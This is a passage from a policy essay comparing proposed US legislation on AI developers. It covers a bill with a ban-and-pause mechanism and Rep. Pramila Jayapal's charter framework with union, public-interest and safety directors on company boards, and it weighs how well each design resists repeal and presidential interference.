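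The same feature makes the department a larger target. A ban and a pause would cost developers far more than an audit would, so they would have strong reason to seek repeal, and a future majority might find L very high. The bill also has to pass first, which the Associated Press considered unlikely in the Congress that is now ending. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly endorsed it, so its supporters can partly answer the claim that only outsiders want such limits.

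Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework makes the most use of organised groups. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter approved by Congress, smaller ones would apply to the new Authority for theirs, and all would have to renew their charters every ten years. Each company's board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. Companies would also have to recognise unions and bargain with them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

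A president could not dismiss those board members, because they would work inside the companies. They could learn of a decision to skip a safety test before any inspector did. But three directors can lose every vote on a larger board, and directors usually have to keep company business confidential and act in the company's interest. Without a right to take concerns to a regulator or a court, they would be less free to speak than an outside watchdog, despite knowing more.

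Jayapal would also fund the Authority from charter fees and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's experience suggests that the fees may not be enough to keep the Authority working, since a leader chosen by the president can decline to use the money. State enforcement is better protected from the president, because an attorney general in California or New York could sue a developer even if the Authority did not, and the president could not dismiss that attorney general for it.
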